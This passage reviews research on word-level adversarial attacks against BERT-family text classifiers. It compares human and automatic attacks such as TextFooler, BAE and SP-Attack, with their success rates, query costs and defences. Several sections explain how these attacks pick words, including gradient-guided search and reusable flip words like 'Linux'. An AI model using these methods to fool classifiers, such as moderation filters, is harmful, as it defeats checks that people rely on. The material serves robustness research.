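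The paper's summary describes the workers' edits as "semantics-preserving word substitutions". The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but nobody checked whether they did. The raters judged each text separately, without comparing edited reviews with their originals.

### Four automatic attacks on the same reviews

Mozes and colleagues ran TextFooler and three other attacks on the same 170 reviews, using the default settings in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, *BAE*, 2020) takes its replacements from a BERT model's fill-mask predictions. Genetic (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018) runs a genetic algorithm on a population of 60 edited texts. SememePSO (Zang, Qi and colleagues, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, 2019) replaces words with others that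 a dictionary describes with the same sememes, or basic units of meaning. It moves a "swarm" of 60 edited texts towards the best versions found so far.

In the table, the yield is again the product of the first two columns. The figures for naturalness, words replaced and queries cover only successful edits that kept the sentiment. The grammar figures cover all the edited reviews.

| Attack | Success rate | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Rough yield | Drop in naturalness (points out of 5) | Reviews with more grammatical errors | Words replaced | Queries |
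|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 8.4% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 4.0% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 5.4% | 140,956 |

The crowdworkers had the lowest yield of the five. They changed the label more often than BAE and Genetic did, but so many of their edits also changed the sentiment that both attacks had slightly higher yields. The excluded neutral texts affect every row, so the small gaps between these three yields may not be real. The gap between the crowdworkers and TextFooler is much too large to explain this way. TextFooler could change the label on nearly every review without changing the readers' verdict, so valid word-level edits clearly existed, and the workers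 missed most of them in about 15 tries.

The automatic attacks had similar success rates against a second RoBERTa model that Mozes and colleagues had trained separately, so the results don't depend on one training run. Success rates vary with the kind of classifier, however. Alzantot and colleagues reported 97% success for Genetic against an older recurrent network, while the faster variant used here reached 38.2% against RoBERTa.

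For successful edits, naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the crowdworkers and any automatic attack. Mozes and colleagues conclude that the edits were of similar quality, but with only about 48 texts from the workers, the comparison is too imprecise to establish that. The interval for the difference between the workers and Genetic runs from 0.12 standard deviations in the workers' favour to 1.22 in Genetic's. The raters also found Genetic's successful edits slightly more natural than the originals, which is more likely to be noise than an improvement.

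Only SememePSO added grammatical errors to a smaller share of reviews than the crowdworkers did. LanguageTool, which counted the errors, found an average of 10.8 per review before any edits, partly because the texts had lost their apostrophes ("can t", "i ve"). BAE raised the average to 15.0. Many of its replacements, such as "liest", "inger" and "udge", look like the word fragments in BERT's vocabulary. Raters in Garg and Ramakrishnan's own study had found BAE's texts more natural than TextFooler's, and its printed examples contain whole words. The library's version of BAE may have lacked a filter for fragments.

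### Did people really need only 11 queries?

Mozes and colleagues mainly emphasise efficiency. The crowdworkers' successful edits took 10.9 queries on average, compared with hundreds or thousands for the automatic attacks. That average excludes the queries used to produce the saliency colours.

Those queries are easy to estimate. Saliency takes one query per word, so one set of colours for an average IMDb review costs about 215 queries, and the workers' total becomes

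$$215 + 10.9 \approx 226.$$

That is less than half of TextFooler's 515 but not far below BAE's 293. The paper doesn't make clear whether the software recalculated the colours after every submission. If it did, the total would be about 2,350, more than four times TextFooler's. TextFooler and BAE also rank words by saliency, and their totals include the queries for that ranking.

The fair comparison is therefore between at least 226 queries for people and 293 for BAE, with similar yields. People still needed far fewer queries than SememePSO's 141,000. The published SememePSO method scores 60 texts in each of up to 20 rounds, which would take up to about 1,200 queries, so most of the 141,000 presumably come from the library's version testing candidate words at each step.

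Query counts also don't measure how long an attack takes. The workers spent about 28 minutes on each review, whereas Alzantot and colleagues reported an average of 43.5 seconds for a successful attack on a film review with a single graphics processor, though against a smaller classifier. A low query count matters most to someone attacking a system that charges for each query or blocks users who send too many. Such an attacker would have the colours only if they could calculate them another way, for instance on a similar classifier of their own.

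Mozes and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could ask a person to make thousands of attempts. They suggest limiting the automatic attacks to the number of tries people get. TextFooler would then use up its 11 queries before it had finished ranking the words, so a useful test would also have to give it the saliency scores without counting the queries needed to compute them.

### One review, five attempts

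One of the 170 reviews recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping. The review praises only the electric planes, says "it boggles the mind" that big stars appear in "one of the dullest movies", and ends with the reviewer going back to a nap. The classifier labelled the review negative. Mozes and colleagues print all five edited versions with their sentiment and naturalness ratings, where 1 means very negative or very unnatural.

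| Version | Main changes | Words replaced | Classifier's label | Sentiment | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0 of 87 | negative | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Crowdworker | "boggles" to "amazes", "dullest" to "simplest" and five others | 7 | positive | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| TextFooler | "dullest" to "neatest" | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| BAE | "dullest" to "liest" | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 3.7 |
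| SememePSO | "dullest" to "deepest" | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Genetic | "pop in this movie" to "dad in this movie" and 13 others | 14 | negative | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The paper's main text prints only the sentence about the stars, in which the crowdworker changed two words. The full review in the appendix shows five more changes: "trouble" to "difficulty", "sleeping" to "resting", "nap" to "break", "neat" to "clever" and "sweet" to "delightful". Most of the substitutions are reasonable synonyms. "Simplest" is not, since a simple film can be a good one, and it replaced the same word that the three successful automatic attacks replaced.

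None of those attacks replaced "dullest" with a synonym either. "Neatest" is praise, "deepest" can be, and "liest" isn't a word. Yet the readers rated all three versions as more negative than the original, presumably because the jokes about falling asleep were still there. Alongside those jokes, "neatest" reads as sarcasm. The classifier seems to have relied so heavily on "dullest" that replacing it outweighed the rest of the review.

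The changed labels are therefore real errors, but replacing "dullest" with "neatest" clearly doesn't preserve the meaning. The crowdworker's version is arguably closer to a rewording, though it makes seven changes where one would do. Genetic failed despite making twice as many changes as the crowdworker, and its text was by far the worst of the five.

### Why the sentiment survived when the meaning didn't

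The same thing happened across all the reviews. In this study, 93% of TextFooler's successful edits kept the sentiment, but raters in earlier work by Morris and colleagues gave its edits only 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Both results can hold because an edit can garble the plot, names and jokes while still making it clear that the reviewer hated the film.

Other studies show the same gap between preserving a text's label and preserving its meaning. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey gave the right label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts. When they saw the edits next to the originals, however, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at 2.47 out of 4, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The gap is even wider for Genetic. The 20 volunteers in Alzantot and colleagues' study chose the original sentiment for 92.3% of its texts, while Morris and colleagues' raters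 gave its edits 2.70 out of 5 for meaning.

The length of the reviews also helped people label them correctly. TextFooler replaced 8.4% of the words, or about 18 in a 215-word review, leaving nearly 200 to convey the verdict. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, where one wrong word matters more. In their survey, people correctly labelled 55.4% of BAE's texts and 63.5% of SememePSO's, compared with 82% for both attacks on the full IMDb reviews.

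In the IMDb reviews, SememePSO replaced "awful" with "terrific" and "positive" with "negative", although Zang and colleagues argue that requiring the same sememes keeps out antonyms. It made such swaps even in reviews whose overall sentiment the readers judged unchanged, so the rest of the review must have outweighed the reversed words.

Part of the difference between 85.9% and 93% for TextFooler may come from the way the researchers combined the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted each person's answer separately, while Mozes and colleagues averaged three or four ratings for each text, which cancels out some individual mistakes. If each reader has an 85.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

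$$0.859^3 + 3 \times 0.859^2 \times 0.141 = 0.95.$$

The two surveys' findings on TextFooler may therefore be closer than their headline figures suggest. The exclusion of neutral texts would have raised the 93% a little further.

### Which words people replace

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) used the crowdworkers' records to compare the words people chose with those chosen by the four automatic attacks. They included only edits that kept the sentiment.

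They measured how often each word occurred in the classifier's training data, then subtracted the natural logarithm of the replacement's frequency from that of the original word. The difference averaged 0.6 for people and 2.5 for TextFooler. Since $e^{0.6} = 1.8$ and $e^{2.5} = 12$, a typical replacement was about half as common as the original word when a person chose it and about a twelfth as common when TextFooler did. The table converts all the differences this way. It also gives the cosine distance between the two words' embeddings and the share of words that appear in a standard list of positive and negative words.

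| Attack | How many times rarer the replacement was | Distance between the two words | Original words with sentiment | Replacements with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| BAE | 7.4 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| Genetic | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |

Human and automatic attacks differ most clearly in word frequency. Hauser and colleagues had suggested that many automatic attacks work by using words that were rare in the classifier's training data. The crowdworkers mostly didn't use such words, yet some of their edits still changed the classifier's label, so rare words can't explain all of its errors. Rare words could still explain much of TextFooler's higher success rate. A defence that looks for them would also work less well against human attacks.

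Crowdworkers' replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every attack except Genetic. The comparison favours Genetic and TextFooler, because both choose candidates using the same kind of embeddings as this test. It also leaves out about a quarter of the crowdworkers' word pairs because they contained a word the embeddings didn't cover.

The average distance was 0.52 in the crowdworkers' successful edits and 0.44 in their failed ones, which shows how hard it was to succeed while following the instructions. Some workers went much further and clearly broke the instructions by replacing "love" with "hate" or "bad" with "great", though readers still judged those reviews to have the same overall sentiment.

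Mozes and colleagues report that people targeted sentiment words slightly more often than the automatic attacks did. Of the words people replaced, 22.9% were on the sentiment list, compared with 21.8% for SememePSO, and only the difference from BAE was statistically significant. The replacements themselves differed more, as people usually maintained the share of sentiment words, while BAE often replaced a sentiment word with a neutral word or a fragment.

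The evidence that people followed the saliency colours is also weak. If they had started with the most salient words, saliency would have fallen from one submission to the next, but the correlation between saliency and submission order was only −0.05. Replacing words with higher saliency succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.26) and lowered the classifier's confidence slightly more (0.12). Mozes and colleagues take this as a sign that people tend to use saliency, though they acknowledge that they can't be certain whether the workers looked at the colours. These two correlations are better evidence that saliency is useful than that people used it. A direct test would compare the saliency of the words people replaced with that of the words they left alone.

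If the workers largely ignored the colours, the original count of 10.9 queries would be fairer to them than the estimate of 226. Repeating the task with the colours removed for half the workers would settle this.

Crowdworkers replaced words near the beginning and end of a review more often than words in the middle. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts, but TextFooler and SememePSO showed the same pattern, and neither processes text from left to right. Reviewers may tend to put their verdict in the first and last sentences, which could explain why both people and software changed words there. However, BAE spread its changes evenly, even though it ranks words in much the same way as TextFooler. The crowdworkers' edits changed the classifier's confidence about equally at the start, in the middle and at the end.

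The first few submissions changed the classifier's confidence the most, and the effect dropped sharply after about the sixth. Workers may have run out of good ideas, but the design of the task could produce the same pattern. They had to make at least 15 submissions even if an early one succeeded, and once the classifier's confidence in the right label was close to zero, later edits could hardly lower it further. Reviews that the classifier still labeled correctly after six tries were also likely to be the hardest ones. Under any of these explanations, an attacker with many texts to choose from would do better to try a few words in each than to keep editing one.

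These patterns come from 43 crowdworkers and one set of informal film reviews. Differences in language skills might explain why some workers did better than others, but the researchers had no information about those skills.

### Sharing the work with software

The crowdworkers had to find both the important word and its replacement. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) presents an interface that lets software do part of this work. In one mode, an automatic attack picks up to five words and lists possible replacements, and the person selects one or types another. Another mode colours words by saliency and updates the colours as the person edits.

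In one example, the attack PWWS changed "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer", replacing "Blue" with a synonym for "sad". A person working with the tool wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead. Both edits changed a RoBERTa classifier's label from positive to negative, but only the second sounds like something a reviewer would write. The classifier's original confidence in "positive" was only 62%, so the label was easy to change.

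You and Lowd tested the system on themselves and produced 532 edited texts. Their success rate was lowest when they worked without help. In both assisted modes, it came close to that of the automatic attacks, and the edits scored better for grammar and plausibility. These scores are weak evidence because You and Lowd designed the system, wrote the edits and rated them. They had not yet run the full study, planned for about 54 participants, when they wrote the paper.

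Language models can also do the work of the human attacker. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) prompts a language model with a text, its correct label and instructions for a small edit, and asks for a version that keeps the meaning but that the same model will misclassify. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses a version of this method for comparison, in which the model replaces words with synonyms and tries up to twenty times. *TF-Attack* (2024) has a separate language model choose the important words without querying the model under attack, much as a person would without saliency colours. It runs up to 20 times faster than earlier attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automatic methods in which language models write natural-sounding edits, which also fooled models not used in the attack.

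LLM-Attack, from *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, is the closest match to the crowdworkers' task. It ranks words by saliency and prompts ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese language model, for 15 synonyms that suit the sentence. It does not change names or pronouns. On IMDb reviews, it changed a BERT classifier's label 53.7% of the time, close to the crowdworkers' 48.8% against RoBERTa. Under the same restrictions, TextFooler changed the label 76.0% of the time.

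Two people then judged the successful edits. They correctly labeled 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, close to the 90.2% for unedited texts, and 78.3% of TextFooler's. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts and 56.5% of TextFooler's. These percentages are consistent with 46 texts per attack, each judged by both people. With a sample that small, the difference in correct labels could be partly chance, but the difference in suspicion is too large for that.

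Applying these shares to the IMDb success rates gives a rough yield of 48% for LLM-Attack and 60% for TextFooler. Better synonyms made the edits much harder to notice, but they didn't produce more classifier errors. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025) trained a model on people's ratings of how suspicious edited sentences looked, then used its scores to steer automatic attacks towards sentences that people are less likely to attribute to a computer.

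## How often one changed word is enough

The crowdworkers who attacked the film-review classifier missed most of the valid edits. Software can help show how many such edits exist by trying every word in the vocabulary in every position of a text. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at MIT, did this for classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, and published a revised version in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025. The automatic search shows how many one-word changes alter a classifier's output, but not how well people would do at finding them.

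The project began with the surprising finding that older attacks often change only one word, even though they can change as many as they need. On AG News, single-word edits made up 17% of successes against BERT for TextFooler, 36% for BAE and 39% for CLARE, which takes its edits from a masked language model's predictions. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the shares were 49%, 67% and 66%. Counts in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* imply that about 36% of a different attack's 6,503 successful edits replaced a single word.

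The same words also appeared repeatedly. In several cases, inserting "online" made the classifier label a business story as technology. If a few words work on many texts, a person could learn them and reuse them without software.

### Defining the score

Xu and colleagues start with the texts that a classifier $f$ already labels correctly, a set they call $D^+$. Each text $x$ has a right label $y$. For a word $w$ from the vocabulary $V$, $S(x, w)$ is the set of texts made by replacing one word of $x$ with $w$, with one version for each position. The word's flip capability, $\kappa$, is the share of texts that it can flip from at least one position:

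$$\kappa(w) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D^+ : f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in S(x,w)\}|}{|D^+|}.$$

The classifier's robustness, $\rho$, is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word fails from every position:

$$\rho = \frac{|\{((x,y),w) \in D^+ \times V : f(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \in S(x,w)\}|}{|D^+| \cdot |V|}.$$

It follows that $\rho$ is 1 minus the average $\kappa$ over the vocabulary.

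In a toy example, a classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Its vocabulary has five words: "fine" (+4), "acting" (+1), "tonight" (0), "awful" (−3) and "Tuesday" (−6, through some accident of training). It correctly labels "fine acting tonight" positive (total 5) and "awful acting Tuesday" negative (total −8).

| Word put in | Flips "fine acting tonight"? | Flips "awful acting Tuesday"? | κ |
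|---|---|---|---|
| fine | no | yes, "awful acting fine" (+2) | 50% |
| acting | no | no | 0% |
| tonight | no | no | 0% |
| awful | yes, "awful acting tonight" (−2) | no | 50% |
| Tuesday | yes, "fine acting Tuesday" (−1) | no | 50% |

Three of the ten pairs flip, so $\rho$ is 70%. The average $\kappa$ is 30%, as it should be.

Only one of the three flips is clearly an error, because "fine acting Tuesday" is still praise. "Awful acting tonight" is not praise, so the change in output was correct, and "awful acting fine" has no obvious right answer. The score counts all three flips equally because it doesn't measure meaning or fluency. A classifier whose output never changed when one word was replaced would therefore score 100%, higher than a perfect sentiment classifier.

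### Estimating it without trying everything

Xu and colleagues kept only the vocabulary entries made entirely of letters, about 20,000 of them. AG News stories in the study average 43 words, so each has around 860,000 possible single-word swaps. They ran the full search once for BERT on each of two datasets, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for Rotten Tomatoes.

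Their shortcut predicts which swaps are promising and tests those first. The program masks one position $k$ of the text, runs the classifier on the result $s_k$, and computes a gradient $g_k$, which describes how the log probability of the right label would respond to small changes in the mask's embedding. It then estimates the log probability for any word $w$ in that position:

$$u = \ln f(y \mid s_k) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}),$$

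where $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ are the embeddings of the word and the mask. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.90 with the word masked, so the first term is −0.105. If the second term is −1.2 for "Linux", the estimate is −1.305, a probability of about 0.27, and "Linux" goes near the front of the queue. The classifier has to run only once per position for this, because the rest is simple arithmetic on stored vectors.

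The program then tests the swaps on the real classifier, starting with the lowest estimates, and stops after 512 failures in a row. In a second pass, it takes the words that have flipped the most other texts with the same label and tries each in its most promising position, again stopping after 512 failures in a row. On Rotten Tomatoes, this took about 12,000 queries per review instead of roughly 640,000.

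Every flip the shortcut finds is real, but it can miss some, so its estimate of $\rho$ is never too low. For BERT, the exact score on AG News was 90.9% and the estimate was 91.5%. On Rotten Tomatoes, the exact score was 83.8% and the estimate was 86.4%. If the exact scores and estimates come from the same texts, the shortcut missed about 7% of the flips on AG News and 16% on Rotten Tomatoes.

### Strong words and fragile texts

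In the full search, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the AG News stories and 12.4% of the film reviews, not far below the averages of 9.1% and 16.2%. So $\rho$ mostly measures a modest ability that nearly every word has, and I suspect this ability has little to do with the words themselves.

Every swap also removes a word. If a short review expresses its opinion in one word, replacing that word with almost anything may flip the label. Putting a neutral word or a mask in each position would show how many flips come from removing the original word, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

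A small group of words was much stronger. Xu and colleagues write that the top 0.1%, about 20 words, could flip "as much as" 38.7% of the AG News stories and 49.4% of the reviews. The 38.7% is probably the figure for the weakest word in the group, since "Linux" alone flipped 49% of the stories. About a quarter of AG News stories are already about technology, so if "Linux" flipped none of those, it must have flipped roughly two-thirds of the rest. Changing one word to "Linux" doesn't turn a report on a football match into technology news, so these flips are errors.

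*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), the MIT News article on the study, reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the reversals in some applications. According to the study's own numbers, this cannot be true for the two datasets with a full search. On AG News, 9.1% of all pairs flip, and the top 0.1% of words appear in 0.1% of the pairs. Even if those words flipped every story, they would account for about 1% of the flips. The correct claim is that one such word can flip up to about half of the texts.

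The strongest words differ between tasks. On AG News, seven of the top ten relate to technology. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never", which can change the correct label as well as the classifier's output. A flipped output is therefore weaker evidence of error on Rotten Tomatoes than on AG News.

Xu and colleagues also removed each of the top ten words from texts that already contained it. On AG News this hardly affected accuracy, presumably because a technology story contains plenty of clues besides a word like "Linux". Yet "Linux" can be enough to make the classifier label a story about something else as technology.

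### Fifty words against four datasets

The group's attack, SP-Attack, uses only the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$. It tries them in different positions until it has found 50 versions that flip the label or has run out of candidates. It then picks the version with the best combined score for similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to BERT. The weights favour fluency so strongly that a 3% worsening in predictability cancels out a rise in similarity from 0.8 to 1. An attack counts as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8.

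The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures in brackets include only the successes that changed one word. SST-2 is another collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler on BERT | CLARE on BERT | SP-Attack on BERT | SP-Attack on DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 65.2 (11.1) | 84.4 (32.6) | 82.7 | 89.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | 72.4 (35.6) | 90.0 (59.6) | 93.5 | 73.2 |
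| SST-2 | 20 | 63.6 (28.8) | 87.5 (57.6) | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 57.2 (33.9) | 83.6 (49.0) | 92.1 | 94.2 |

SP-Attack, using one word from a list of 50, did about as well as CLARE did with no limit on the number of words. A $\rho$ of 90.9% and a success rate of 82.7% on the same dataset are compatible, because $\rho$ is an average over words and the attack needs only one word that works.

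SP-Attack used 470 queries per film review, compared with CLARE's 1,460, but finding the 50 words had already taken about 12,000 queries for each sentence searched. If that search covered 1,000 sentences, as the estimates of $\rho$ did, SP-Attack would need to attack more than 12,000 reviews before it saved queries overall. The search also needs gradients, and so access to the classifier's weights. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it. Anyone with the list could then use it by hand, which is the most direct link between this automatic search and handcrafted attacks.

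### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 100 texts from each of two datasets. TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all succeeded on every one of these texts. Two workers rated each edit.

| SP-Attack's edits | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.02 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Workers agreed that the original label still fitted | 87% | 93% |

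Morris and colleagues set a standard of an average score of at least 4 for preserved meaning. The news edits fail this standard and the review edits barely pass. Even the review result is doubtful, because the workers rated similarity, which is a looser test than preserved meaning. The two workers gave the same similarity rating only 31% of the time on AG News and 42% on Rotten Tomatoes. The fluency scores fall between "contains some grammar errors, but can be understood" and "fluent", so a strict grammar check would probably reject many of the edits too.

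The label ratings are more encouraging, and they matter more for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake. Multiplying them by the success rates gives a rough real-error rate of 72% on AG News and 87% on Rotten Tomatoes. The crowdworkers in the earlier study achieved about 28%, though on much longer reviews and without a list of strong words. The 72% and 87% figures may be somewhat high, since workers may be more likely to agree with a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves. The paper also gives no ratings for unedited texts, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the edits.

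### Training on single-word changes

The group's defence, SP-Defense, trains the classifier further on altered texts that keep their original labels. For half of each training batch, it uses gradients to find a harmful one-word swap. For the rest, it randomly chooses whether to keep the original text, make a random swap, or swap in a word at least 2.7 times as common under another label.

According to the paper's summary, $\rho$ rose by 14.6% for BERT and 13.9% for DistilBERT, and SP-Attack's success rate fell by 30.4% and 21.2%. These figures are percentage-point changes averaged over the four datasets. BERT's average $\rho$ rose from 81.3% to about 96%, or 18% in relative terms, and the attack's average success rate against it fell from 87.6% to 57.2%, or 35% in relative terms. For DistilBERT, the relative changes were a 17% rise in $\rho$ and a 25% fall in the attack's success rate.

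The averages hide a lot of variation, as the results for BERT show.

| Dataset | ρ on training texts | ρ on test texts | SP-Attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| SST-2 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

The headline gains in $\rho$ were measured on texts that the classifier had trained on. On test texts, the average gains were 8.7 points for BERT and 8.4 for DistilBERT, mostly due to the hate-speech data. Training BERT with purely random swaps produced 5.4 of its 8.7 points. Chandler's example of an attack success rate cut "almost in half" compares SP-Defense (33.7%) with this random training (66%) on AG News, where SP-Defense did best. Against DistilBERT on film reviews, SP-Attack succeeded as often after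 the defence as before it.

The score of 99.8% on Rotten Tomatoes looks too good. It means that almost no word, including "awful", could change the label of a training review, whichever word it replaced, but replacing "wonderful" with "awful" often should. Some of the training swaps train the classifier to make this mistake, because they put a word typical of negative reviews into a positive one and keep the label "positive". The much lower score on test reviews suggests that the classifier had partly memorised the training reviews. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed (87.7% before and 87.5% after), but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether it still responded to single words that reverse a verdict.

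Total success rates fell only slightly for attacks that could change more than one word. Averaged over the four datasets, CLARE's one-word success rate against BERT fell by about 17 points, but its total success rate fell by only 6, so it made up most of the difference by changing more words. TextFooler's total success rate fell by about 5 points.

### Replacing the medical terms in a paper

SP-Attack makes a tiny change selected to cause a classification error. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) instead made large changes without using the classifier to choose them. Their classifier, built on a BERT-type encoder for scientific papers, reads a paper's title, abstract and details such as keywords. It assigns any of 61 labels, such as "case report" or "randomised controlled trial", which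 describe how a study was done, not which disease it concerned. Changing the disease should therefore leave most labels unchanged.

Software found the terms for drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily processes, and replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of them. The milder version used synonyms, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". The stronger version used a different concept of the same type, replacing "colorectal cancer" with "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV". The harshest test replaced every term with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or swapped random words.

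On 33,205 test papers, the harshest test lowered the classifier's micro-F1 from 0.668 to 0.573. Micro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. The classifier lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously got right. SP-Attack had a much larger effect with one word, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. This difference fits TextFooler's results, where choosing the right words did far more damage than changing the same number at random.

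The classifier may have been right to drop some labels after the random edits. Ming and colleagues assume that these edits don't change the correct labels, but deleting "randomised" from an abstract could remove the only evidence that the study was a randomised trial. The smaller losses from replacing only terms are better evidence that the classifier relies on a paper's topic.

The best training method hid the medical terms in half of the training papers behind markers such as "disorder" or "chemical", and penalised the network for keeping information about a paper's topic. Under the harshest test, micro-F1 rose to 0.604, recovering about a third of the loss, and the share of correct labels lost fell to 19.9%. Accuracy on unaltered papers rose very slightly, to 0.671. Hiding the terms produced nearly all of the improvement, since the network lost 25.3% of the correct labels when trained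 with the topic penalty alone.

Hiding terms during training helped most clearly with randomised trials in humans, where it cut the drop in score under the harshest test from 0.192 to 0.101. But topic words are sometimes real evidence. A phrase like "a 45-year-old man" is a good sign of a case report. After the combined training, the classifier missed a veterinary trial on pigs that the original had labelled correctly, apparently because it now gave less weight to words about animals.

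## Expert edits that change the right answer

Xu and colleagues' robustness score doesn't penalise a classifier for ignoring a word that reverses a text's meaning. Detecting this fault requires edits that change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits, most of which changed the right answer, to test items from ten datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. In nearly all its errors on the edited reviews, BERT kept the label it had given the original.

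### How the researchers wrote the edits

A contrast set is a test text together with small expert edits of it. Formally, it is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ is an edited version with the right answer $y'$, $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. In practice, Gardner and colleagues didn't choose a formula for $d$ or a number for $\varepsilon$. They relied on the judgment of researchers who knew each dataset well and in most cases had built it.

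The expert edits were meant to fill gaps in ordinary test data. Test items usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so both contain the same accidental patterns, and a model that learns them will do well on the test. The researchers wrote their edits without looking at a model's output, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses. Their results therefore measure how often a model fails on edits that an expert considers natural, whereas TextFooler's success rate measures how often a search can find at least one edit that causes an error.

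Three researchers reversed the sentiment of 488 IMDb test reviews and 100 validation reviews, editing each once. In one negative review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end"; in the edited version, the writer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". Writing and checking the reviews took about 70 hours, or about seven minutes per review if that is the researchers' combined total. Edits for most of the other datasets took one to three minutes each. The slowest edits, which changed a sentence's grammatical structure, took 10 to 15 minutes.

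PERSPECTRUM is a sentence-pair task in which a model judges whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The researchers negated the claim and left the argument unchanged. For instance, they changed a claim that pupils should wear uniforms into a claim that schools should ban them. The argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions then supports the claim instead of opposing it. One person took about a minute to write each of the 217 edits, and two others spent a minute each judging the new label.

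Researchers who hadn't written the edits labelled at least 100 originals and an edited version of each. They were about as accurate on the edited versions as on the originals, so confusing edits probably don't explain the models' errors.

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues later tested DistilBERT on the same 488 film reviews in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024). They found that the average edit distance, divided by the length of the longer version, was 0.136, or about a seventh of the text, which is much more than a word or two.

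| | BERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, film reviews | RoBERTa, claims and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 93.8% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on edited versions | 84.2% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| People, originals / edited | 94.3% / 93.9% | 94.3% / 93.9% | 91.5% / 90.3% |
| Consistency | 77.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

### Why consistency can be much lower than accuracy

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. Suppose there are ten sets, each with one original and four edits, and a model gets 42 of the 50 texts right, an accuracy of 84%. If the eight errors fall in eight different sets, only two sets are entirely correct and consistency is 20%. If they fill two sets with four errors each, the other eight sets are correct and consistency is 80%.

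Consistency also depends on the size of the sets, because a model has more chances to fail on a larger set. Comparing the ten datasets, whose consistency ranged from 8% to 78.8%, is therefore risky. The film reviews and the claims have only one edit per original, so their figures are easier to interpret.

When examples come in pairs, and a model gets a share $a$ of the originals and a share $b$ of the edited versions right, consistency must lie between $a + b - 1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For BERT on film reviews, that range is 78.0% to 84.2%. The reported consistency of 77.8% is just below it, which may be due to rounding or a slightly different set of originals. Consistency this close to the minimum means that BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong.

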